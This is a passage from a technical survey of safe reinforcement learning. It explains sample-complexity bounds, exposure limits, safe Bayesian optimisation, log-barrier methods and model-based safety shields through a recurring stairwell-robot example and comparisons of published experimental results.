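The extra data is needed because a small error in estimated cost can make the best policy appear to break the budget. The algorithm would then reject that policy and could lose a lot of reward. To avoid this, it must estimate cost to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, which in the example is a tenth of $\varepsilon$. Ten times the precision takes 100 times the data. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, so the problem itself requires the extra data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for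 Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a strict bound with the same $1/\zeta^2$ dependence for agents that maximise average reward instead of discounted reward.

These results assume a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes that assumption, so the agent collects data by running episodes. With $H$ steps per episode, it needs roughly $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes in the relaxed case and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ in the strict one.

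The strict bound becomes enormous for a rare catastrophe, because the margin can never exceed the budget. A stairwell robot with a budget of 0.001 falls per episode has a margin of at most 0.001, so with 200 steps per episode, the ratio $H^2/\zeta^2$ is at least 40 billion. The relaxed version is not a real alternative at the same $\varepsilon$, because with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the final policy could fall in about one episode in ten and still qualify. Reducing the permitted excess to 0.001 would take 10,000 times as much data. These are worst-case figures, and a typical room may be much easier than the hardest one of the same size.

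### Why a sample bound does not make sampling safe

A bound on the number of samples does not limit the harm done while collecting them. Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm requests the same number of samples for every state-action pair. In the stairwell room, those pairs include driving forward at full speed from the edge. This does no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would go over the edge repeatedly.

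Liu and colleagues' agent has to reach each state by itself, and it is designed to explore optimistically. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their estimated cost. It therefore treats these actions as safer than the data suggests, while a conservative safety critic does the opposite. In the strict case, a tighter budget compensates for this optimism in the final policy.

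They do limit violations during training, but only in total:

$$CV(K) = \max\Bigl(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones in this sum. With a budget of 0.001, a policy that is certain to fall exceeds the budget by 0.999, but 999 episodes with policies that never fall bring the total back to zero. Liu and colleagues mention a stricter measure from earlier work that adds up only the excesses.

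Even in the strict case, "zero violation" means only that the average cost stays within the budget, so the final policy may still fall as often as the budget allows. That policy is a mixture of all the policies used in training, some of which may exceed the budget even though the average does not.

### Limiting exposure to unsafe actions

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that an agent without a model will do some damage, and try to limit the number of unsafe actions it takes. They call this number the *exposure*, and it includes unsafe actions that happen to end well.

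In their simplest problem, the agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, and any action that can ever cause damage counts as unsafe. The agent drops an action the first time it causes damage. If action $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$, the agent takes it $1/\mu_a$ times on average before dropping it, so the expected exposure $E$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[E] \le \sum_{a\ \text{unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

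An action that causes damage one time in ten adds 10 to this limit, and one that causes damage once in 100,000 times adds 100,000. Yet each unsafe action causes damage only once, and the agent never drops a safe action by mistake. This is an excellent result if a violation is as minor as a scratch, but even one violation per unsafe action is too many if it is a catastrophe.

When the designer tolerates some risk, a single accident no longer proves that an action is unsafe. The agent has to run a statistical test, and detecting unsafe actions faster means discarding more safe ones. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of damage, and the agent should normally keep actions with a chance of 5 per cent or less. If it may wrongly discard up to one in twenty of those, Castellano and colleagues' bound is about 146 trials of each unsafe action. If it may discard up to one in five, the bound falls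 to about 79.

In a full environment, damage may also appear several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues keep a table that marks pairs of state and action as unsafe. The agent marks a pair if it causes damage directly, or if it leads to a state where every action is already marked. Warnings therefore spread back to earlier states, as they do in a safety critic. The expected number of samples needed to mark every unsafe pair is at most

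$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\ln(SA+1)$$

Here $L$ is the lag, the longest delay before damage can appear, and $\rho$ is a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability. For 1,000 states, 4 actions, a lag of 3 steps and $\rho = 0.1$, the bound is about 1.3 million samples. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in 100,000, the bound rises to about 13 billion. Castellano and colleagues describe the bound as loose. Their limit on expected exposure equals this bound, so the theorem would hold even if every sample were an unsafe action.

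They also tested the approach on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle. An agent that had already learned the table reached its goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary agent reached it in about half, even after 50,000 episodes. But the table came from two million earlier episodes, which ended early whenever the robot hit something. The experiment shows that knowledge of the danger speeds up later learning, but the comparison doesn't count the collisions that provided this knowledge.

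### Asking for help

Plaut and colleagues drop the assumption that mistakes are recoverable and give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent sees its situation and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over the run. With a 0.1 per cent risk per step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 37 per cent.

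Plaut and colleagues want the agent's *total* chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer. This is much more demanding than the usual objective in learning theory, which requires only that the *average* loss per step approach zero. An agent could meet the usual objective while causing more and more catastrophes, as long as they became rarer. Plaut and colleagues also want the agent to ask for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

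Their first result is that, in general, an agent that meets the second goal is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. So besides access to help, the agent needs a way to tell when it can safely act alone.

The positive result requires two further assumptions. The first is *local generalisation*, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is almost as safe in the present one. The loss in safety is at most $L$ times the distance between the situations. This is similar to the smoothness assumption in CoLSafe-MDP, except that the agent doesn't need to know $L$. If a person tells the robot to brake two metres from the edge, braking is probably also right at 2.05 metres.

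The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules, such as "brake when closer than some distance", that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. An adversary who could pick every distance exactly could keep a learner guessing about the threshold indefinitely, but the class is learnable if the distances are random enough. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves both goals. They write that a policy class that is learnable without catastrophic risk is also learnable with it "if the agent can ask for help".

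The agent in this model needs no safe starting policy, no resets and no cost signal, which makes the result unusually general. But the result holds only in the limit of long runs, and the mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. It also guarantees only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor, so if the mentor wrongly believes that the grate will hold, the robot will drive onto it.

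## Can safe optimisation methods learn from fewer trials?

Safe optimisation methods can learn from tens of trials when a policy has few adjustable settings and each trial gives a graded measurement of safety. These methods certify whole policies, whereas Murali and colleagues' algorithm certified one state at a time. The engineer describes a policy by a short list of numbers, $x$, such as the robot's top speed and its distance from the wall. A trial runs the policy once and returns a noisy reward $f(x)$ and a noisy safety score $g(x)$, which must be at least a threshold $h$. Most of these methods use no other information from the run.

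### Predicting untested settings

Bayesian optimisation chooses each trial by predicting the results of settings it has not tried. It usually makes these predictions with a *Gaussian process*, which gives every setting an expected score and a measure of uncertainty. The engineer first chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the scores of two settings should agree. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

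$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the typical size of the scores, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two settings can be before their scores have little to do with each other. After some trials with measured scores $y$, the prediction at $x$ has this mean and variance:

$$\mu(x) = k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

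The matrix $K$ contains the kernel values between tested settings, $k_x$ contains those between $x$ and the tested settings, and $\sigma_n$ is the size of the measurement noise. The uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them. A pessimistic estimate of the score is $l(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious the estimate is.

### SafeOpt, step by step

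SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these estimates to avoid unsafe trials. Like Murali and colleagues' algorithm, it needs a safe starting setting and a known Lipschitz constant $L$. It certifies a new setting $x'$ as safe if $l(x) - L\,\lvert x - x'\rvert \ge h$ for some already certified setting $x$.

SafeOpt then identifies certified settings that might earn the highest reward or allow it to certify more settings. It tests the most uncertain of these, updates the Gaussian process and repeats.

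Suppose the stairwell robot drives towards the edge and brakes at a fixed point. The engineer wants the highest speed at which it still stops at least 0.5 metres before the edge. Speeds start at 0.5 m/s and rise in steps of 0.1 m/s. The engineer sets $L$ to 2 metres of clearance per m/s, $s$ to 1 metre, $\ell$ to 0.5 m/s, the noise to 5 centimetres and $\beta$ to 2.

| Trial | Speed tested | Measured clearance | Pessimistic clearance | Highest certified speed |
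|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m/s | 1.10 m | 1.00 m | 0.7 m/s |
| 2 | 0.7 m/s | 0.90 m | 0.80 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 3 | 0.8 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.69 m | 0.8 m/s |
| 4 | 0.8 m/s | 0.78 m | 0.71 m | 0.9 m/s |

After the first trial, the clearance at 0.7 m/s is at least 1.00 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.60 metres, so SafeOpt may test that speed. At 0.8 m/s the same calculation gives 0.40 metres, which is too little. The third trial falls just short of certifying 0.9 m/s, but repeating it reduces the uncertainty enough to certify that speed. If the true clearance at 0.9 m/s is 0.63 metres, SafeOpt will never certify 1.0 m/s, because the clearance there could be as low as 0.43 metres.

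The robot found a good speed in four trials without breaking the limit. Two features of the problem made this possible. Smoothness meant that each trial provided information about other speeds. For example, the test at 0.7 m/s reduced the uncertainty at 0.8 m/s from 1.10 metres either way to 0.22. The graded clearance also showed how much room was left, as in the earlier braking example.

The savings shrink as the number of settings grows. SafeOpt searches a grid, so with 20 values per setting, three settings give 8,000 combinations and six give 64 million. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) says that such algorithms become impractical above about three settings. A neural-network policy can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, far above that limit.

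### The gap between the theorem and the software

In the example, $\beta$ was simply set to 2. SafeOpt's safety theorem doesn't allow that. One valid formula is

$$\beta = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{\det(I + K/\lambda)}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $R$ bounds the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance assumed in the Gaussian process, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. The difficult quantity is $B$, an upper bound on the function's norm in a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), the family of functions that the kernel can build. The norm is larger for functions that are tall or that rise and fall sharply. If $B$ were 10 in the stairwell example, the pessimistic clearance after the first trial would be at most 0.60 metres, and SafeOpt could not certify even 0.6 m/s.

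According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had avoided this calculation by fixing $\beta$ at a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. They tested the consequences on 100 random functions of one variable with a true norm of 10. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run:

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
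|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Performance here is the share of the possible improvement above the safety threshold that the algorithm achieved. SafeOpt was safe with the correct norm, but almost a third of its runs never got started. Choosing a very large bound $B$ on the norm doesn't solve this problem, because it makes exploration even harder. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody currently knows how to derive a numerical value for this bound from realistic knowledge of a machine.

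Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimisation (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. If the noise never exceeds $E$, a measurement $y$ at $x$ certifies every $x'$ that satisfies

$$y - E - L\,\lvert x - x'\rvert \ge h$$

The true score at $x$ is at least $y - E$ and can't fall faster than $L$ allows, so this guarantee holds with certainty. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which certified setting to test, but a poor choice can only waste trials. LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of finding a good solution, although it performed well in these tests.

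The main objection to LoSBO is that it still needs a Lipschitz constant, which the engineer may not know. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this constant is about as hard to estimate as an RKHS norm. It proposes deliberately overestimating the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. *PACSBO* (2024) likewise estimates the norm from data. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) defends LoSBO on the grounds that engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation.

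The defence is convincing for a problem like the stairwell, because an engineer who knows the robot's brakes can argue for a bound in metres of clearance per m/s but would struggle to argue for one on an RKHS norm. The bound may still be wrong, since a constant derived for a dry floor may be too low for a wet one. The experiments also gave LoSBO an unusual advantage, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true function and added 10 per cent. They point out that estimating $L$ from trials on a real machine would be circular, since those trials would already have to be safe.

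### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt can also miss the best policy because it expands only from settings it has already certified as safe. Suppose the robot's only setting is its distance from the left wall. Routes near either wall are safe, but those in between lead into the stairwell. If SafeOpt starts on the left, it stops at the edge of the left-hand safe region, even if the right-hand route is faster.

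Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get across such gaps by watching the robot during the trial. Their algorithm works in three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state.
2. It tests pairs of policies and starting states, to learn which policies can keep the robot safe from which states. These become backup policies.
3. It tries policies outside the certified set. If the robot is about to leave the states for which it has a backup, the backup takes over.

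A policy that would have caused a fall therefore results only in an interrupted trial. When an uninterrupted trial reveals a new safe region, the algorithm returns to the earlier stages and explores it. Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to keep an attached pendulum balanced.

GoSafe's second stage needs many trials because it must search over starting states as well as policies. A seven-jointed robot arm has seven joint positions and seven joint speeds, and ten values of each would give $10^{14}$ starting states. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids this search by using the states that the robot already passes through during its trials. If the future depends only on the present state, a policy that completed a safe run from the start must also be safe from every state along the way. Each safe run therefore provides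 a backup policy for many states without extra trials.

The GoSafeOpt paper reports that its method performed considerably better than SafeOpt on a real seven-jointed arm that had to follow a path. This is good evidence that backups can extend safe search to complex robots, but the method scales better only in the number of states. GoSafeOpt still chooses from a finite set of policy settings, and its guarantee depends on a bound on the RKHS norm, so Fiedler and colleagues' criticism applies to it too.

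The backups also limit the kinds of safety rule that GoSafeOpt can enforce. The rule must apply to each moment separately, as a minimum distance from an obstacle does. If the rule limited a total over the whole trial, the trial policy and the backup could each stay within the limit but exceed it together. The algorithm also needs a bound on how far the robot can move between two measurements of its state, or the backup might take over too late.

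### Log barriers

An algorithm can handle more settings if it stops trying to map the whole safe region and makes small improvements from a safe starting point instead. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with LB-SGD, which minimises

$$B_\eta(x) = f_0(x) - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \alpha_i(x)$$

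Here $f_0$ is the loss, the negative of the reward, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is the remaining margin on safety limit $i$, such as the clearance beyond the required 0.5 metres. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm goes to negative infinity, so the penalty grows without bound. The penalty pushes $x$ away from the boundary with a strength proportional to $\eta/\alpha_i$. With $\eta = 0.1$, this ratio is 0.25 at a margin of 0.4 and 2.5 at a margin of 0.04.

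The penalty alone does not ensure safety, because a large step could jump over the boundary. LB-SGD therefore limits the length of each step to

$$\min_i \; \frac{\alpha_i}{2\lvert\theta_i\rvert + \sqrt{\alpha_i M_i}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the rate at which the safety score changes in the direction of the step, and $M_i$ limits how quickly that rate can change. This ensures that no step uses up more than half of any margin. In the stairwell example, the margin at 0.8 m/s is about 0.28 metres. If $\theta$ is 1.3 and $M$ is 1.7, the speed can rise by at most about 0.08 m/s before the next measurement. Noise makes both quantities uncertain, so the algorithm uses a low estimate of the margin and a high estimate of the rate.

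To find a direction, LB-SGD compares the results of settings slightly to either side of the current one, keeping these test settings within the safe region too. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, with a chosen high probability, every setting the algorithm tests is safe. The proof assumes that the algorithm starts with some safety margin, that bounds on smoothness and noise are known, and that, near the boundary, some direction improves all the nearly exhausted margins at once.

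The number of measurements LB-SGD needs grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^7$ in the general case, where $d$ is the number of settings and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in the solution. Doubling the number of settings quadruples the measurements, which is much slower growth than the exponential growth possible with Bayesian methods. But halving the error takes 128 times as many measurements. Usmanova and colleagues attribute a factor of $1/\varepsilon^3$ to safety, because the algorithm needs very precise measurements close to the boundary. Unlike SafeOpt, LB-SGD is guaranteed only to find a point that small changes can't improve, which may be far from the best one.

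The experiments compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and with LineBO, which handles more settings by applying SafeOpt along one line at a time. On a simple problem with four settings, LB-SGD needed fewer measurements than either. It took 0.8 seconds of computing time, compared with 41 for LineBO and 213 for a faster variant of SafeOpt. On a harder curved function, also with four settings, LB-SGD did better than SafeOpt and about as well as LineBO.

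The difference was larger with 10 and 20 settings, where SafeOpt is impractical. LineBO tended to get stuck when the best solution lay on the safety boundary, because few lines from a nearby point led to a safe improvement. With 20 settings, LineBO took 1,038 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for LB-SGD. When Usmanova and colleagues moved the solution away from the boundary, LineBO no longer got stuck and could be very efficient. LB-SGD's advantage is therefore greatest when the safety limit restricts performance, which is also when safe exploration is hardest.

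LB-SGD also trained a policy with about 588,000 parameters on Safety Gym's three robots. The policy first learned an easier version of the task, then moved to one with a smaller goal. After the change, LB-SGD stayed within the cost limit while a Lagrangian-type method exceeded it, though LB-SGD earned slightly less reward. The result shows that the method can work at this scale, but its safe starting point came from the earlier training. The algorithm also estimated its updates from a learned model of the environment, and the proof's assumptions about noise did not hold, so the guarantee does not cover this experiment.

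### Learning safely from human judgements

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends log barriers to problems where nobody can measure the reward or the safety margin directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a system's outputs and training favours the outputs they prefer. In this paper's setting, people compare pairs of outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness, and say whether individual outputs meet each harmlessness requirement.

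The ZO-LBPG algorithm estimates the safety margins from judgements of individual outputs. It then changes the policy slightly in many random directions and compares pairs of outputs to learn which changes help. Both outputs in a pair use the same random seed, so only the policy change can make them differ, which reduces noise. The step limit is similar to LB-SGD's.

The safety theorem covers every policy the algorithm runs, including the slightly changed ones. With high probability, each main policy keeps a margin of at least $c\eta$ on every requirement, and each changed policy keeps at least half of that, where

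$$c = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{\ell}{18\,m\,L_V}\right)^{m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of requirements, $L_V$ limits how fast their values can change, and $\ell$ is how fast the policy can improve its smallest margins near the boundary. Even in the best case, where $\ell = L_V$, $c$ falls from about 0.08 with one requirement to about 0.00001 with three, so the guaranteed margin can be tiny.

The theorem also assumes a safe starting policy, behaviour that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a known formula linking an output's quality to the probability of each human answer. If people's judgements of harmfulness don't follow this formula, the estimated margins could be wrong. Each requirement, like a CMDP's cost budget, limits only an average, so some outputs can still be harmful.

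To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with $d$ parameters, ZO-LBPG needs roughly this much data, leaving out constants and logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{6}} + \frac{d^3}{\varepsilon^{5}} \;\text{ outputs} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{8}} + \frac{d^5}{\varepsilon^{7}} \;\text{ human judgements}$$

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the leading terms do not depend on $d$, but those terms dominate only when the error $\varepsilon$ is extremely small. With just eight parameters, the $d^5$ term is larger until $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.00003.

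In a small simulated problem with 18 parameters, none of ZO-LBPG's policies broke a requirement in ten runs of up to 2,000 updates. An existing method that adjusts penalties during training came closer to the best reward, but about two thirds of its policies broke at least one requirement. Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they adjusted eight parameters added to a 3-billion-parameter language model. ZO-LBPG raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no estimated violations. The other method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its policies broke the requirement.

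Software simulated all the human judgements in the language-model test. Each update used 1,024 individual outputs and 512 pairs, with 256 simulated evaluators for each question. Tuning eight parameters over 300 updates therefore took about 157 million simulated answers.

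## Does learning a model of the environment reduce the number of failures?

Learning a model of the environment can reduce failures, because an agent can use harmless steps to learn how the environment responds to its actions, and then predict failures it has never had. Most safe optimisation methods reduce a whole trial to a reward and a safety score, but a model-based method learns from every step. Suppose the stairwell robot completes 100 crossings of 200 steps each without a fall. A safety critic would have no falls to learn from, but a model would have 20,000 examples of how an action changed the robot's speed and position.

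Suppose the robot has only braked on open floor, where it took half a metre to stop from 1 m/s. If it learns that braking removes 1 m/s of speed every second, it can calculate that stopping from 2 m/s takes 2 metres. A plan to start braking at 2 m/s when the stairwell is 1.5 metres away would end in a fall, so the robot can reject the plan without trying it.

The model predicts only where the robot will be. To tell whether that position is a failure, the agent also needs a description of the unsafe states or a cost function, which it may have to learn. Methods differ in which of these the agent receives in advance.

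### Looking two steps ahead

SPICE receives a description of the unsafe states from its designers and learns only how the system moves. In the experiments, it collected ten real episodes, fitted a one-step model to all the data so far, and trained its policy on 70 simulated episodes before updating the model again. After the first, unprotected round, a shield checked every action before the agent took it.

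The shield works backwards from the safety limit by calculating a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on a program's inputs that guarantees a given property of its output. If a program adds 1 to a number $x$, the weakest precondition for a positive output is that $x$ is greater than −1. In SPICE, the program is the learned model, its inputs are the current state and the next few actions, and its outputs are the states that follow.

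Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must keep its speed $v$ at or below 1. Each action $a$ is an acceleration, and the model is

$$v' = v + 0.1a + \varepsilon, \qquad -0.01 \le \varepsilon \le 0.01$$

where $v'$ is the next speed and $\varepsilon$ is an unknown error. The current speed is 0.9, and the shield looks two steps ahead. It assumes the largest possible error at each step, so the two actions $a_0$ and $a_1$ must satisfy

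$$0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.01 \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_0 \le 0.9$$

$$0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 + 0.02 \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8$$

If the policy proposes $a_0 = 1$, the speed could reach 1.01. The shield instead picks 0.9, the closest first action to the proposed one that leaves a safe continuation, because the car can then brake slightly with $a_1 = -0.1$. (The paper gives 0.8, which would be correct only if the car could not brake.) The car takes only this first action, and the shield repeats the calculation at the next step. The shield can do this even if the car has never broken the speed limit.

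The example also shows why planning further ahead is hard. The allowance for error grows by 0.01 with every step, so after a hundred steps it reaches 1, and only a plan that stops the car would satisfy the limit.

Anderson and colleagues found the same problem when they varied how many steps ahead the shield planned. One step was usually too few, because the agent could reach a state with no safe action left. Planning very far ahead also increased violations on several tasks, because the accumulated error could rule out every sequence of actions. SPICE then relied on a simple backup controller that could not always keep the agent safe. The main experiments used five steps.

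### How many violations the shield prevented

The main experiments compared SPICE with CPO, which has no model, and with a version of SPICE that replaced its shield with a conservative safety critic. The table shows training violations on eight of the ten tasks. None of the three methods had any on the other two.

| Task | CPO | Model with safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
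| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle beside the route | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle across the route | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |

Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had, on average, 89 per cent fewer violations than CPO and 73 per cent fewer than the critic version. These averages are geometric means of the ratios between methods, so a very large ratio on one task can change them a lot. The 73 per cent figure comes mostly from the mountain car task and the task with an obstacle beside the route. On the other six tasks in the table, the same calculation gives a reduction of only about 8 per cent.

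The critic version also learned a model, so comparing it with SPICE measures the benefit of the shield, not of the model. Comparing it with CPO is more relevant to the value of a model, and by the same average the critic version had about 60 per cent fewer violations than CPO. This suggests that a model helps, but the critic version also used a different algorithm to train its policy, so the comparison does not isolate the model's effect.

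SPICE still had more than 1,000 violations on each of three tasks. One reason is that it replaces its learned model with a straight-line approximation around the current state, which is inaccurate when the motion is strongly curved. Another is that it looks only five steps ahead, which is half a second if the stairwell robot takes ten actions per second. At 2 m/s the robot travels at most a metre in that time, but it needs 2 metres to stop, so the shield would allow its actions until a fall was unavoidable. A critic can learn to predict danger further ahead, which may be why the critic version did better on three of the tasks.

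### Checking the whole task

In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu attribute SPICE's remaining violations to these two weaknesses. Their method, VELM, also receives the unsafe states in advance and starts with a random, unprotected policy, but it checks safety over the whole task instead of a few steps.

To make this possible, VELM looks for a formula that describes how the system moves. It searches through combinations of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sines and cosines until it finds one, $f$, that fits the recorded steps. It then allows for error in the prediction:

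$$F(s,a) = f(s,a) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action, and $\varepsilon$ is large enough to cover every error in the data so far. If a later step falls outside the predicted range, VELM learns a new formula.

A neural policy is too complicated to check over a long task, so VELM trains a simpler controller to imitate it. This controller calculates each action from a weighted sum of the state variables. VELM calculates every state the controller could reach under the model, and adjusts the controller until none of them is unsafe. The neural policy may then take any action whose possible results all lie within this verified set of states. If an action could lead outside the set, the simpler controller acts instead.

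For the stairwell robot, the verified set might include driving at 2 m/s when the edge is 2.3 metres away but not when it is 1.8 metres away. The controller would then take over while the robot still had room to stop. In a cruise-control simulation, the controller also sometimes had to brake well before a possible crash.

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated tasks, six of them from SPICE's own experiments. VELM took 99.7 per cent fewer unsafe steps than SPICE overall, and had almost no violations after the first, unprotected policy. It intervened less often than SPICE on nine of the ten tasks. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it intervened on 12 per cent of steps and SPICE on 81 per cent. Fewer interventions leave the neural policy freer to learn, and VELM usually earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored safety.

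The exception was a simulated molecular network with seven state variables, which started close to its unsafe region. VELM intervened on 49 per cent of steps there and had almost no violations, but it earned noticeably less reward.

The same tests included a Lagrangian method that also learned a model. It tried to limit the average safety penalty across episodes simulated in that model but did not check individual actions, and it kept violating the limits for longer than VELM did. A model is therefore not enough to prevent failures, because the agent also has to use it to reject dangerous actions.

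These results are strong evidence that looking further ahead prevents violations when a short formula can describe the system. All ten tasks provided a short list of state variables, so the results do not show whether the formula search would work with camera images, where each pixel is a separate variable.

### Reachable sets without equations

The safety layer in black-box reachability, the 2022 approach, uses recorded movements and a limit on random disturbances to calculate the set of states a robot could reach next. It does not need to find a single correct formula for the robot's motion.

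The speed-limit example shows how data can replace an equation. Suppose the car's speed changes by $b \times a$, plus a disturbance of at most 0.01 either way, and $b$ is unknown. An acceleration of 1 raises the speed by 0.10, so $b$ must be between 0.09 and 0.11. An acceleration of 2 then raises the speed by 0.205, which narrows the range for $b$ to between 0.0975 and 0.1075.

The car now drives at 0.9 and must stay at or below 1 on the next step. It has to allow for the largest possible value of $b$:

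$$0.9 + 0.1075a + 0.01 \le 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \le 0.84$$

If $b$ had been known to be exactly 0.1, the car could have accelerated at 0.9. The difference is due to uncertainty about $b$, which more data would reduce. The real calculation follows the same principle, but it handles many variables at once and uses geometric shapes instead of single intervals.

The method still depends on a limit on disturbances that an engineer has to provide and that the data alone cannot prove. If a gust of wind or a wet floor can change the speed by 0.03, the calculated range will be too narrow. The layer also needs the locations of the obstacles. With this prior knowledge, it can avoid learning from collisions.

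### Planning for the worst plausible model

Learned models are less reliable in some situations than in others. If a robot has driven mostly at low speed, its model's predictions deserve less trust at high speed. Several recent methods therefore estimate the model's uncertainty and evaluate each policy by the worst outcome consistent with the data, an approach called *pessimism under model uncertainty*.

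As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use a set of plausible models. In their idealised algorithm, a Gaussian process predicts the next state with mean $\mu_n(s,a)$ and uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after $n$ episodes. A possible rule of motion $f$ is plausible if every component of its prediction satisfies

$$|f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)$$

where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the range. The practical form of their safety test permits a policy $\pi$ only if

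$$\max_{f\ \text{plausible}} J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

so that its expected cost stays within the budget $d$ in the worst plausible case. As in the earlier braking example, a policy that fails this test may pass once further data has reduced the uncertainty.

ActSafe collects data to reduce this uncertainty. It first chooses permitted policies that visit the states where the model is least certain. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never learn enough to certify the best policy.

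The theory guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that every policy used in training stays within the cost budget. It assumes a known cost function, a set of safe starting policies, smooth dynamics and costs, and normally distributed noise. It also needs a bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics, which Fiedler and colleagues said nobody knows how to derive from realistic knowledge of a machine.

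The number of episodes that the theory requires grows at least as fast as $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the length of an episode and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the final reward. Doubling the length of an episode therefore multiplies the bound by at least 64.

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, used a Gaussian process model to explore two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart with a pole, for only ten episodes. It never broke the safety limits while it learned. A version without pessimism, which trusted the model's average prediction, did break them, as did an exploration method that ignored safety. Both versions of ActSafe had a model, so the difference between them must come from how they handled uncertainty. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

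Ten episodes is also far fewer than the 1,000 unprotected episodes in ADVICE, but the difference does not measure how much data the model itself saved, because ActSafe's tasks were simpler and it knew the formula for the cost in advance.

### Testing a policy in several sampled models

Finding the exact worst plausible model is usually too hard because there are infinitely many plausible models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, replaces this search with a finite sample of models and requires a policy to be safe in all of them. As described earlier, Vignola and colleagues assume a known limit on the initial model's error and a policy that stays under the budget by a margin.

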